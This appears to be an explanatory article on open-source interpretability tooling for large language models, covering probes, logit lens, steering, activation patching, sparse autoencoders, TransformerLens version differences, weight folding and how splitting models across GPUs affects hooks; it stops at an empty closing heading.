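# Open tools and reproducible recipes for interpretability research on large language models

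## What interpretability experiments ask of software

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Training sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody designs the computation that results. Interpretability research tries to work out what that computation is. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that researchers understand a network's decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as finer control. Some researchers divide the network into parts and study what each one does. Others start from a human concept and look for the parts that correspond to it.

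Interpretability researchers need to see the intermediate values a model computes, which ordinary use doesn't show. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that commercial interfaces return the finished text but not these values. The paper also observes that experiments on a network's internals follow one pattern, in which researchers insert their own code between the steps of the network's computation. The software therefore has to pause the run at a chosen step, let researchers read and change the values, and then resume.

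### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes the prompt "The truth is the", a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in where they cut, and Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model looks up each token, including the final "the", in a table called the embedding matrix and gets a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Any vector that the model computes at a given layer and token is an activation.

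Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what happens next in each layer. If x is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

m = x + Attention(LN(x))

x′ = m + MLP(LN(m))

and passes x′ on. LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before the next step uses it. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies it by learned matrices and adds the result to the current token's stream. This is how the final "the" can come to carry information about "truth". A head never draws on later tokens.

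The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it is

MLP(m) = W_out · g(W_in · m)

where W_in and W_out are learned matrices and g is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The numbers that come out of g are the activations of the neurons. W_out turns them back into a vector of the residual stream's length.

After the last layer L the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix W_U, the unembedding, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step, in slightly different notation, as

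y = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

where h_L is the residual stream after the last layer and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, though only the prediction at the last one extends the text. To get a second token, the program appends the first to the prompt and runs the model again.

An experimenter may read or change the values at any of these points: the embedding, the output of a single head or of the whole attention step, the neurons, the MLP's output, the residual stream between layers, and the final logits. Each location needs an address made up of a layer, a component and a token position. A change at one address can affect later layers at the same position and at later positions, but never an earlier position, because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it.

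### The basic operations

*Reading an activation* means copying a vector while the model runs. Researchers usually do this with a hook, a function they attach to a part of the model, which the program calls whenever the computation reaches that part. Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can also read a single component's output and multiply it by W_U to see which tokens' logits it directly raises or lowers.

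*A probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect some property of the input. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses a standard form, logistic regression:

P(hazard | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are parameters learned in training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation. It gives no evidence that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, and part of the accuracy may come from the probe learning the task itself. Some researchers therefore train a second probe on randomised labels for comparison. The gap between presence and use can be wide. *Interpretability without actionability* reports in its subtitle that mechanistic methods failed to correct a model's errors "despite near-perfect internal representations".

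*The logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer ℓ:

z_ℓ = W_U · LN(h_ℓ)

The highest scores in z_ℓ show which tokens the residual stream favours at that depth. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the technique to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. It also describes the tuned lens, a refinement that trains a small correction for each layer because intermediate vectors do not always suit the final output matrix. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Papers also differ on whether the formula includes the normalisation. *Interpretability without actionability*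 omits it, so two groups who both report "logit lens" results may have computed different things.

*Steering* writes to the model instead of reading from it. The researcher adds a direction v to an activation, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, build the steering vector v from two activations taken at the same layer under contrasting conditions. They subtract the baseline activation from the target activation and divide by the length of the difference, so α alone sets the steering strength. Too large an α makes the text degenerate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that a score based on the logit lens predicts which layer to steer at (correlations between 0.63 and 0.92) and which concepts respond to steering at all (correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 across five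 models).

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one from another run. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, several asked without prompting for something of this kind, a way to test whether the model uses what the lens displays. The experiment takes two prompts and three runs. A source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris". A target prompt that differs as little as possible, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the target prompt, but at one layer and position the software substitutes the activation saved from the source run. If the answer moves to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to bring about the source behaviour in the new context. Ferrando and colleagues write the effect as

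effect = diff( f(x), f(x | do(h = h̃)) )

where f(x) is the normal output, h̃ is the substituted activation, and diff is a measure such as the change in a token's logit. A null result is harder to read. Lincroft and colleagues take an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information lay elsewhere, but Ferrando and colleagues cite cases in which later components compensated for an intervention, and that could hide a real effect. The replacement can also be an average over many prompts, a vector of zeros or random noise. Zeros and noise are riskier, because they can push the model into states that it never reaches by itself.

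*A sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of a very large set. For an activation z it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc · (z − b_dec) + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries of f can be zero. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, which penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that single features match human concepts better than single neurons do, since most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The copy is imperfect, and Ferrando and colleagues cite a measurement in which the error was 1 to 15 per cent of the activation's variance. Software that runs an SAE in the middle of a model must either add that error back or let it distort all later computation.

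### A worked example: three neurons in layer 16

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small but complete example of an intervention. They run Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has released, on the prompt "The truth is the". The computation proceeds as usual up to the MLP of layer 16, where the experimenter sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token only. The remaining layers then run, and the most probable next token changes from "truth" to "lie".

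In PyTorch, the software framework in which most of this research takes place, the same experiment looks like this:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)

def set_neurons(module, args):
    acts = args[0].clone()                  # [batch, token, neuron]
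    acts[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10.0   # last token only
    return (acts,)

w_out = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = w_out.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
try:
    result = model(**tok("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt"))
finally:
    handle.remove()

print(tok.decode(result.logits[0, -1].argmax()))   # " lie"
```

In Llama's code, the matrix W_out is named `down_proj`, and its input vector holds the neurons' activations. The experiment therefore needs a pre-hook, which runs before the matrix multiplication. A forward hook runs afterwards, when changing the input no longer affects the result, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the reference page for hooks that cover every module at once. This mistake raises no error, and the model just outputs "truth". The companion page, PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook*,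 adds that the hook receives only arguments passed by position, not those passed by name. The call to `handle.remove()` is also needed, because otherwise the hook stays on the loaded model and alters the next experiment.

Python counts from zero, so `layers[16]` in the code is the seventeenth layer. The index -1 means the last token of the current run, so if the hook stayed in place while the model wrote a longer text, it would fire again at every new token.

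The example is weak evidence about the model because it shows only that these three values are enough to flip one completion. Testing whether the neurons are related to truth in other sentences would require more prompts, other neurons as a control, and a check that 10 is within the range those neurons normally reach.

### What can be open

Anyone with enough computer memory can run the example because Meta lets people download the weights. "Open" can also mean several other things, and some releases are open in one sense but not another.

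| What someone releases | What it lets another researcher do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, read its activations and change them |
| Training data | Check whether the model saw a given text in training |
| Training code | With the data, retrain the model or a variant of it |
| Experiment code | Rerun a published measurement |
| Trained interpretability components (probes, steering vectors, SAEs) | Use the same instrument without training it again |
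| A running service that exposes internals | Experiment on a model too large for local hardware |

A model with downloadable weights is open-weight, which is a weaker claim than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires three things of an open-source AI system in version 1.0 of its AI definition: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Developers may describe data they cannot share instead of publishing it. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 components into three cumulative classes. The highest class, "Open Science", is stricter than the Initiative's definition because it calls for the datasets themselves and for checkpoints saved during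 training. The framework also separates completeness (which components a developer releases) from openness (whether the licences permit free use). This distinction matters in practice, since about 65 per cent of models on the Hugging Face hub had no licence, according to the paper.

Both schemes cover the model and how it was made, but not the hooks, probes and trained dictionaries that experimenters add. Other researchers may therefore be unable to rerun a study even if its model is fully open.

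### Three tests that go by similar names

A claim that a result is "reproducible" may mean that the same code was rerun, that the result was replicated with new code, or that the same finding appeared in a different model. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, names the first two. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls a result reproducible when an independent group obtains it with the authors' artifacts (their code and data), and replicable when the group builds everything afresh. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match usage in other sciences, so a "replicated" badge from early 2020 certifies what a "reproduced" badge has certified since.

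Rerunning the same code may not return the same numbers. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the last digits, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine processes together. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's raw logits identical to the last bit, regardless of which other requests share the batch. The guarantee holds only if the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch layout stay the same. In the three-neuron example, rounding differences would matter only if two tokens were nearly tied. A rerun also repeats any bugs in the original code. Writing new code from a paper's description is therefore a harder test, and it also exposes whatever the description left out.

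Finding the result in another model tests the scope of the claim, not the soundness of the original measurement. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), most work in the field interprets one fixed task in one fixed model. The three-neuron result cannot be restated as it stands for a second model, where neuron 394 would be an unrelated neuron. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) raises this problem for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers claim carry out a given task. He proposes that two circuits might correspond in their function, their position, the time they emerge during training, their connections to other components, or the region of weight space they occupy.

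Trott then tested part of this on Pythia, a family of small open models that its developers trained several times from different random starting points. Using nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, he measured how much attention each head pays to the immediately preceding token. Heads that specialise in this appeared consistently across runs at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 per cent of the variance. The heads' positions in the network varied a good deal more. So the mechanism was consistent along one of his axes and only partly along another, even though the models were very similar. Trott did not intervene on the heads, and he notes that the attention pattern is only a precondition for the function.

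### Instrumentation recipes

An instrumentation recipe is the code, settings and steps that another person needs to take the same internal measurements. Desai and colleagues use the phrase for what they release alongside their system. Their paper gives details such as the exact models, four GPUs of a named type, 16-bit precision, the points in each layer where they capture activations, the token position from which they compute steering vectors, and the layer at which they add those vectors. The code above contains the whole recipe for the three-neuron example except the library versions, the numerical precision and the revision of the weights.

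Readers can misinterpret a number when a paper omits a small detail of how it was computed. To save memory, Desai and colleagues keep only the k highest-scoring tokens from each logit-lens reading and compute probabilities among those alone. This preserves the tokens' ranking but makes every percentage higher than it would be over the full vocabulary. Anyone who repeated the measurement without knowing this would get different figures from the same activations.

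## Libraries that read and change a model's activations

The script for the three-neuron experiment works only on models whose code follows Llama's naming. GPT-2's code calls the corresponding matrix `c_proj` instead of `down_proj` and keeps its layers under a different path. To run one experiment on ten model families, a researcher has to learn each family's names and write the code for hooks, storage and clean-up. Interpretability libraries handle most of this work.

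TransformerLens is the main library of this kind. Neel Nanda wrote it after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. He explains in the README that open software for using and training models was excellent, but very little existed for looking inside them. Its core features follow those of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. A user loads a model, runs it once with `run_with_cache`, and gets the output and a dictionary of activations keyed by standard names.

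### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens standardized activation names by running every model through a single transformer implementation, `HookedTransformer`, which had hook points built in. The library copied the weights of models such as GPT-2, Llama and Pythia into this implementation. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, users could then run the same interpretability code on another model just by changing the model's name. However, the shared code became hard to read because it had to handle every small difference between model families.

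It also had to get every difference right. Most open-weight models come with reference code in the Transformers library of Hugging Face, the company that hosts them, and a researcher using code that departs from it is studying a slightly different model. Some of these departures reached users. Version 2.9.0 of TransformerLens brought a number of models closer to their behaviour in Transformers, according to the library's *Releases*. In a smaller case, a code snippet in the comments on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* loads a modified GPT-2 and then resets a constant in each normalisation layer by hand, because TransformerLens overwrites the value that came with the model.

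*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a different design on 17 April 2026. `TransformerBridge` wraps the Hugging Face model without changing it. For each architecture, a short piece of code called an adapter identifies the model's embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block modules, and the bridge places hook points with uniform names on them. A new architecture now needs an adapter instead of a full reimplementation. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families, while 3.0 covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at release.

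Not all of those 9,000 models have been tested. Contributors run a verification suite that compares an adapter's outputs with the Hugging Face model's, but often on a small stand-in. As of September 2026, the TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes an adapter for MiniMax-M2, whose published versions have more than 100 billion parameters. Contributors checked the adapter on a tiny model with the same architecture, found identical logits, and listed the full-size models as still needing verification on larger hardware. This test can confirm that the adapter's mapping is correct, but not that the full model loads and runs.

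Wrapping also has drawbacks. Hugging Face's code now controls the loop over layers, so a user can no longer start a run in the middle of the model from a saved activation. The `start_at_layer` option raises an error, according to TransformerLens' API reference, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Uniform names can also hide differences between models. The hook at the MLP input reads the residual stream before normalisation in most models, but in OLMo 2, which normalises in a different place, it returns the residual stream after attention. The bridge doesn't offer separate query, key and value input hooks for DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models, which compress their attention inputs.

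The bridge still requires some reimplementation, because it sometimes has to recompute an attention step to expose the values inside it. While adding a model that uses DeepSeek's kind of attention, contributors found that the bridge read a setting for position encoding but never applied it, so its recomputed attention differed from the original by up to about 0.005. They also corrected this for DeepSeek-V3.

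By default, the bridge adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the start of any text string it runs, even for models trained without one. When it generates text, it ignores this setting and follows the model's own tokenizer. The same prompt can therefore be one token longer in a cached run than in generation, which shifts every position index by one.

### Folding normalisation into the next matrix

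The change most likely to alter a published number is in how the library treats weights when it loads them. Layer normalisation first centres and rescales its input x:

n = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β. The next step is usually a matrix W with a bias b. Written out, the two together are

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W · diag(γ)) n + (b + Wβ)

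where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A program can therefore store W′ = W · diag(γ) and b′ = b + Wβ, drop γ and β from the normalisation layer, and get the same output. *Further comments*, a note on the library's design, gives the same formula in transposed form and argues that it never makes sense to treat the scale and the matrix as separate objects.

Folding leaves the output the same but changes the vector that the normalisation layer passes to the matrix. Suppose n = (1, −1), γ = (2, 0.5), β = (0, 1), W = (1, 4) and b = 0. With the original weights, the layer passes on (2, 0.5), and the matrix output is 2 + 2 = 4. After folding, W′ = (2, 2) and b′ = 4, so the layer passes on (1, −1), and the output is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. A hook on the matrix's input therefore returns (2, 0.5) before folding and (1, −1) after.

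Version 2 folded by default. It also centred all the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the entries of every residual vector average to zero. Comments in the source file, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*, describe this as deleting one direction of the residual space. The model's output doesn't change, since the next normalisation layer would have subtracted the mean anyway. Version 2 also centred the unembedding, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Centring the residual stream is safe only if the model's normalisation subtracts the mean. Llama's normalisation doesn't, and it has no β, so for Llama models folding only moves γ.

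Version 3 does none of this unless the user asks, so its activations match those from Hugging Face's own code and differ from version 2's.

```python
# Version 2: folds and centres while loading
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Version 3: keeps the original weights
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
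bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()   # brings back version 2's processing
```

Installing version 3 does not by itself change any results, because the old `HookedTransformer` class is still there and folds as before. Results change when someone replaces the loading call and leaves out the last line. The TransformerLens migration guide explains this step, but a script that omits it can still run without an error because the bridge accepts the old hook names as aliases.

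### Reusing a saved probe or steering vector

Folding doesn't change the values that enter or leave a neuron's non-linear function, so an experiment such as setting three neurons to 10 has the same effect in both versions of the model. Vectors from other parts of the model need more care, but the effect of folding on them can be worked out algebraically.

Suppose a researcher trained a probe on the input to the matrix in the example above, using the original weights, and got w = (1, 1) with bias −1. On the activation (2, 0.5) the probe's score is 1.5, which indicates that the property is present. On the folded activation (1, −1) the score is −1, which indicates that the property is absent, though the model and the text are the same. Replacing w with γ ⊙ w and the bias with −1 + w · β corrects the probe exactly. The new weights are (2, 0.5) and the new bias is 0, so the score on the folded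 activation is 1.5. A steering vector for the same place must instead be divided by γ, entry by entry.

Folding leaves the residual stream unchanged, so the difference there comes from centring. For GPT-2, the version 2 vector is the version 3 vector with the average of its entries, a, subtracted from each entry. When a probe trained on version 3 activations runs on version 2 activations, its output loses the term a · Σw, where Σw is the sum of the probe's weights. Since a differs from token to token, adjusting the threshold won't fully repair the probe. Moving a probe from version 2 to version 3 is usually safer. The entries of a version 2 vector sum to zero, so if training starts from zero weights and doesn't rescale individual entries, the probe's weights also sum to zero and the extra term vanishes.

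Later layers subtract the mean from the residual stream, so a steering vector added there has the same effective direction in versions 2 and 3. Its strength can differ, though, if the researcher scales it to length one, as Desai and colleagues do. Suppose, for illustration, that 36 per cent of the version 3 vector's squared length lies along the direction removed by subtracting the mean. After scaling, that vector has an effective length of only 0.8, while the version 2 vector keeps its full length of one, so the same α steers 25 per cent harder with the version 2 vector. The real share depends on the model and the concept.

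The API reference also lists the logit lens among the analyses that need the old processing, together with residual-stream norms and the direct effect of single components on logits. In version 2, W_U already contains the final layer's γ, so a script can multiply a component's output by W_U without applying γ separately. On the original weights, the same script leaves γ out and may rank the tokens differently. Anyone who publishes a probe or a steering vector should therefore state the library version, the processing options and the exact hook.

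### Loading a model across several GPUs

In version 2, the `n_devices` option spread a model's layers over several GPUs. The developers still called this support experimental in the notes for version 2.14.0 in TransformerLens' *Releases*, and version 3.0 dropped it. Larson wrote that the right way to support several GPUs under the bridge was not yet settled, and he planned to restore the feature within three months.

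By June 2026 the API reference listed `n_devices` again, next to two new options, `device_map` and `max_memory`, though the migration guide still wrongly described `n_devices` as removed. The option now uses Hugging Face's software to split the model across GPUs. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.multi_gpu module*, asking for four devices produces a "balanced" device map, which assigns the model's parts to GPUs, and a memory table that limits the map to those four. Hugging Face's software then moves the activations from one GPU to the next during the run, and the bridge only has to put the input tokens on the GPU that holds the embedding. With the "auto" map, weights that don't fit on the GPUs go to ordinary memory or to disk, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. By September the maintainers had also added tests for multi-GPU loading and fixed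 several bugs.

A library that wraps a model's existing code also inherits its bugs. In *Multi-GPU inference requires 6 patches to modeling_zaya.py*, the user trohrbaugh listed six places where a model's own code assumed a single GPU and failed under an automatic device map. Zyphra, the model's developer, thanked him for the fixes and recommended running the model in vLLM instead. A wrapper around such a model would fail in the same places, and no adapter could prevent these failures.

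### What pyvene, baukit, nnterp and Interpreto add

Baukit, which David Bau released in 2022, requires less learning than TransformerLens, whose users have to learn a vocabulary of components. It is a set of utilities for tracing and editing activations in a local PyTorch model, and it suits researchers who already know the names in their model's code. Pyvene is higher-level. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, its users configure an intervention scheme, and the library attaches the hooks that collect or overwrite activations. It therefore suits studies that run the same kind of intervention at many locations. Pyvene can also run on top of nnsight, a library from Fiotto-Kaufman's group that records an experiment as a graph before running it.

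Clément Dumas's nnterp (2025) offers a standardised interface to transformers. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) group it with nnsight and TransformerLens as software that extracts a model's activations but doesn't learn concepts from them or label those concepts. Their own library, *Interpreto*, uses nnsight to split a model at a chosen layer and collect activations, then learns concepts from them, labels the concepts, and estimates how much each one matters to the output. It offers 15 ways to learn concepts, including sparse autoencoders. A separate module has ten attribution methods, which score how much each word of the input contributed to a prediction.

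Poché and colleagues took activations from one layer of Qwen3-0.6B on 100 news texts, learned 20 concepts and had GPT-4.1-nano label them, all in under three minutes on a consumer graphics card with 10 GB of memory. The first ten labels include "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References", which are hard to tell apart. They acknowledge that labels can be vague and redundant. When a concept makes no sense, they add, the fault may lie with the model, the learned concepts or the labelling, and researchers lack ways to find out which. Interpreto does not yet support probes, and its developers don't plan to add circuit analysis.

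### Speed on a single machine

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four of these libraries in a January 2025 preprint. On one machine with four H100 GPUs, they measured how long each library took to load a model and to run activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts.

| Library | Loading, in seconds (GPT2-XL / Gemma-7B / Llama-3.1-8B) | Patching, in seconds (same models) |
|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 / 6.1 / 4.5 | 0.073 / 0.220 / 0.352 |
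| pyvene | 3.1 / 6.3 / 5.7 | 0.074 / 0.222 / 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 / 21.6 / 20.6 | 0.205 / 0.208 / 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 / 6.4 / 6.0 | 0.073 / 0.227 / 0.335 |

On the two larger models, the libraries' patching times were within about 10 per cent of each other, and TransformerLens was slightly the fastest. On GPT2-XL, however, TransformerLens took almost three times as long as the other libraries, which the paper's text doesn't mention. It also took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long to load each model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the slower loading to converting weights into a standard format. They advise choosing a library for its features and ease of use, which seems right for work on one machine, where a user loads the model once and then runs many experiments.

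The comparison predates the bridge by more than a year. The bridge skips the reimplementation and, by default, the weight processing, so much of the loading gap may have disappeared, but this can't be confirmed from the 2025 figures.

### Who keeps the software running

A library that nobody maintains soon stops working, because new models appear every month and Hugging Face changes its own library. TransformerLens depended on very few people. Bryce Meyer maintained it after Nanda moved on, and in 2025 he asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He wanted $10,000 for two months of his own work on the bridge and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have paid for him to manage the library through the rest of that year.

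These are small sums for software with that many users. One supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months himself and disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year.

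Then Meyer had to step back. Larson, a software engineer who knew him from a previous job and had begun contributing in autumn 2025, became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 two months later. The handover worked, but it depended on a personal contact. Other libraries have institutional support. The US National Science Foundation supports nnsight, and the French government's France 2030 programme and industrial partners support Interpreto.

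The bridge partly addresses this shortage of labour, because an adapter takes far less work than a reimplementation. Larson also set out to have Anthropic's Claude models draft adapters. One resulting contribution to the repository, from the summer of 2026, adds about a dozen architectures and credits Claude Fable 5 as co-author. The position-encoding error in the DeepSeek-style attention was discovered during this work.

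Larson intends to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version, and the old hook names may be removed too. Running code from papers that used version 2 will then require that version, along with releases of PyTorch and Transformers old enough to work with it.

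## Why models spread over many GPUs are hard to study

The three-neuron experiment runs on one graphics card (GPU) because the model is small. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each and fit on a 24 GB consumer card. The 70-billion-parameter version needs 140 GB, more than an 80 GB data-centre card can hold. Researchers have to divide it among several cards, which also splits some of the activations that a hook would read.

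### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) counts 32 bits (4 bytes) per parameter for GPT-2, so its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, needs about 0.5 GB. Newer models are usually released with 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to 8 or 4. The numbers in brackets in this table are the fewest GPUs of each size (24, 48 and 80 GB) that could hold the weights alone.

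| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB (1 / 1 / 1) | 8 GB (1 / 1 / 1) | 4 GB (1 / 1 / 1) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB (6 / 3 / 2) | 70 GB (3 / 2 / 1) | 35 GB (2 / 1 / 1) |
| 405 billion | 810 GB (34 / 17 / 11) | 405 GB (17 / 9 / 6) | 202.5 GB (9 / 5 / 3) |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (84 / 42 / 25) | 1,000 GB (42 / 21 / 13) | 500 GB (21 / 11 / 7) |

Real set-ups need more cards because software that splits a model usually requires a number that divides its attention heads evenly. A model that would fit on 11 cards then has to run on 16, which normally means two machines. Desai and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B on four 48 GB cards. The weights took 35 GB of each card, leaving 13 GB for everything else.

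Part of that remainder goes to the KV cache, the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, which the software keeps so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

For Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model with 94 layers, the key-value cache takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 bytes per token, or 188 KiB, the figure given in *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures*. A single text that fills the model's 128,000-token context therefore needs 24.6 GB of cache, which is more than a consumer GPU can hold.

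Some methods also need gradients, which measure how much a small change in each activation would change the output. To compute them, the software works backwards through the layers, so it has to keep the intermediate values from the forward run until it has used them. Storing a gradient for every weight adds 2 bytes per parameter, which takes the 70-billion-parameter model from 140 to 280 GB. Fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, needs about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, or 1,120 GB for the same model.

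Analyzing a model can take more memory than the model itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.5 GB, *Democratizing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Schacht, 2026) allows 2 to 4 GB for the activations of one run and often 10 to 50 GB of working space for batch analysis.

### Where the activations go when GPUs share a layer

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, which compute the layer together. A tiny MLP with two inputs, four neurons and two outputs shows how, leaving out normalisation:

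m = (1, 2)

W_in has the rows (3, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1)

W_out has the rows (1, 1, 2, 1), (0, 2, −1, 3)

On one GPU, W_in · m is (3, 2, 3, −1). After ReLU, the neuron activations are (3, 2, 3, 0), and W_out turns them into (11, 1). Adding this to m gives the new residual stream, (12, 3).

With two GPUs, GPU A stores the first two rows of W_in and the first two columns of W_out, and GPU B stores the rest.

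| Value | On GPU A | On GPU B |
|---|---|---|
| Input m | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Neurons | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Output before the sum | (5, 4) | (6, −3) |
| Output after the sum | (11, 1) | (11, 1) |
| Residual stream | (12, 3) | (12, 3) |

Each output number is a sum over neurons, so each GPU can sum the contributions of its own neurons. The GPUs then exchange these partial sums and add them, an operation called an all-reduce. Every GPU receives the full total because its slice of the next matrix takes the whole vector as input, so each all-reduce leaves a complete copy of the residual stream on every GPU.

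Attention is split the same way. Each GPU takes some of the heads and holds their attention patterns, keys and values, and a second all-reduce combines the heads' contributions. Many systems also split the unembedding by vocabulary, which leaves the logits in pieces until the software gathers them. Some save memory by dividing the residual stream between GPUs by token, so each vector is whole but exists on only one GPU.

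Tensor parallelism shards hidden states across devices inside a layer. Desai and colleagues write that it leaves hidden states sharded, but the vectors their system records at layer outputs have the model's full width. The logit lens and most steering methods work on the residual stream, so they are easier to adapt to models spread over many GPUs than experiments on single neurons.

The three-neuron script shows how splitting a model over GPUs breaks neuron indexing. Each MLP in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so splitting it over four GPUs puts 3,584 on each. Neuron 5490 becomes number 1906 on the second GPU, and neuron 8929 becomes number 1761 on the third. A hook that uses index 5490 fails because no GPU has that many neurons. If the experiment changed only neuron 394, the same hook would run on all four GPUs without an error and change neurons 394, 3978, 7562 and 11146.

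Steering before the sum can also give wrong results without raising an error. If the hook adds v = (1, 0) to the partial output on both GPUs in the small example, the total becomes (13, 1) instead of (12, 1), which doubles the steering strength. With eight GPUs, the steering would be eight times the intended strength. A hook that steers after the sum has to make the same change on every GPU. If it changes only one copy, the GPUs compute their parts of the next layer from different inputs, and the sum of those parts is wrong.

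A linear probe can still work on partial outputs, because the weighted sums from each GPU add up to the right score as long as the software counts the bias only once. This doesn't work for an SAE, because its ReLU has to be applied after the partial outputs are added. In the example, applying ReLU to the second number on each GPU before adding gives 4 instead of the correct 1.

### Other ways to divide the work

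Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or machine a group of consecutive layers. In the small example, GPU A would compute the whole MLP and send (12, 3) to GPU B, which holds the next layer. Activations stay whole, so ordinary hooks work, but code that compares layers on different devices has to move vectors between them. The device maps in TransformerLens place layers in a similar way. Without further scheduling, the GPUs run one at a time, so most are idle at any moment.

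Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Such a model replaces one large MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, but all 235 billion must stay in memory, 470 GB at 16 bits, because the next token may need different experts. If GPU A holds one expert and GPU B another, a token sent only to the expert on B leaves no expert activation on A. The number of tokens that reach a hook on an expert therefore varies, and researchers need the routing record to tell which positions those tokens came from.

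Data parallelism puts a full copy of the model on every GPU and gives each copy different prompts. An experiment needs no changes except code to collect the results. Data parallelism speeds up a study of many prompts, but it doesn't help with a model too large for one GPU.

Large deployments combine these methods, often with tensor parallelism inside a machine and pipeline parallelism between machines. To find an activation, a researcher then also needs to know which GPU holds it and at what offset.

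### What fast inference hides from hooks

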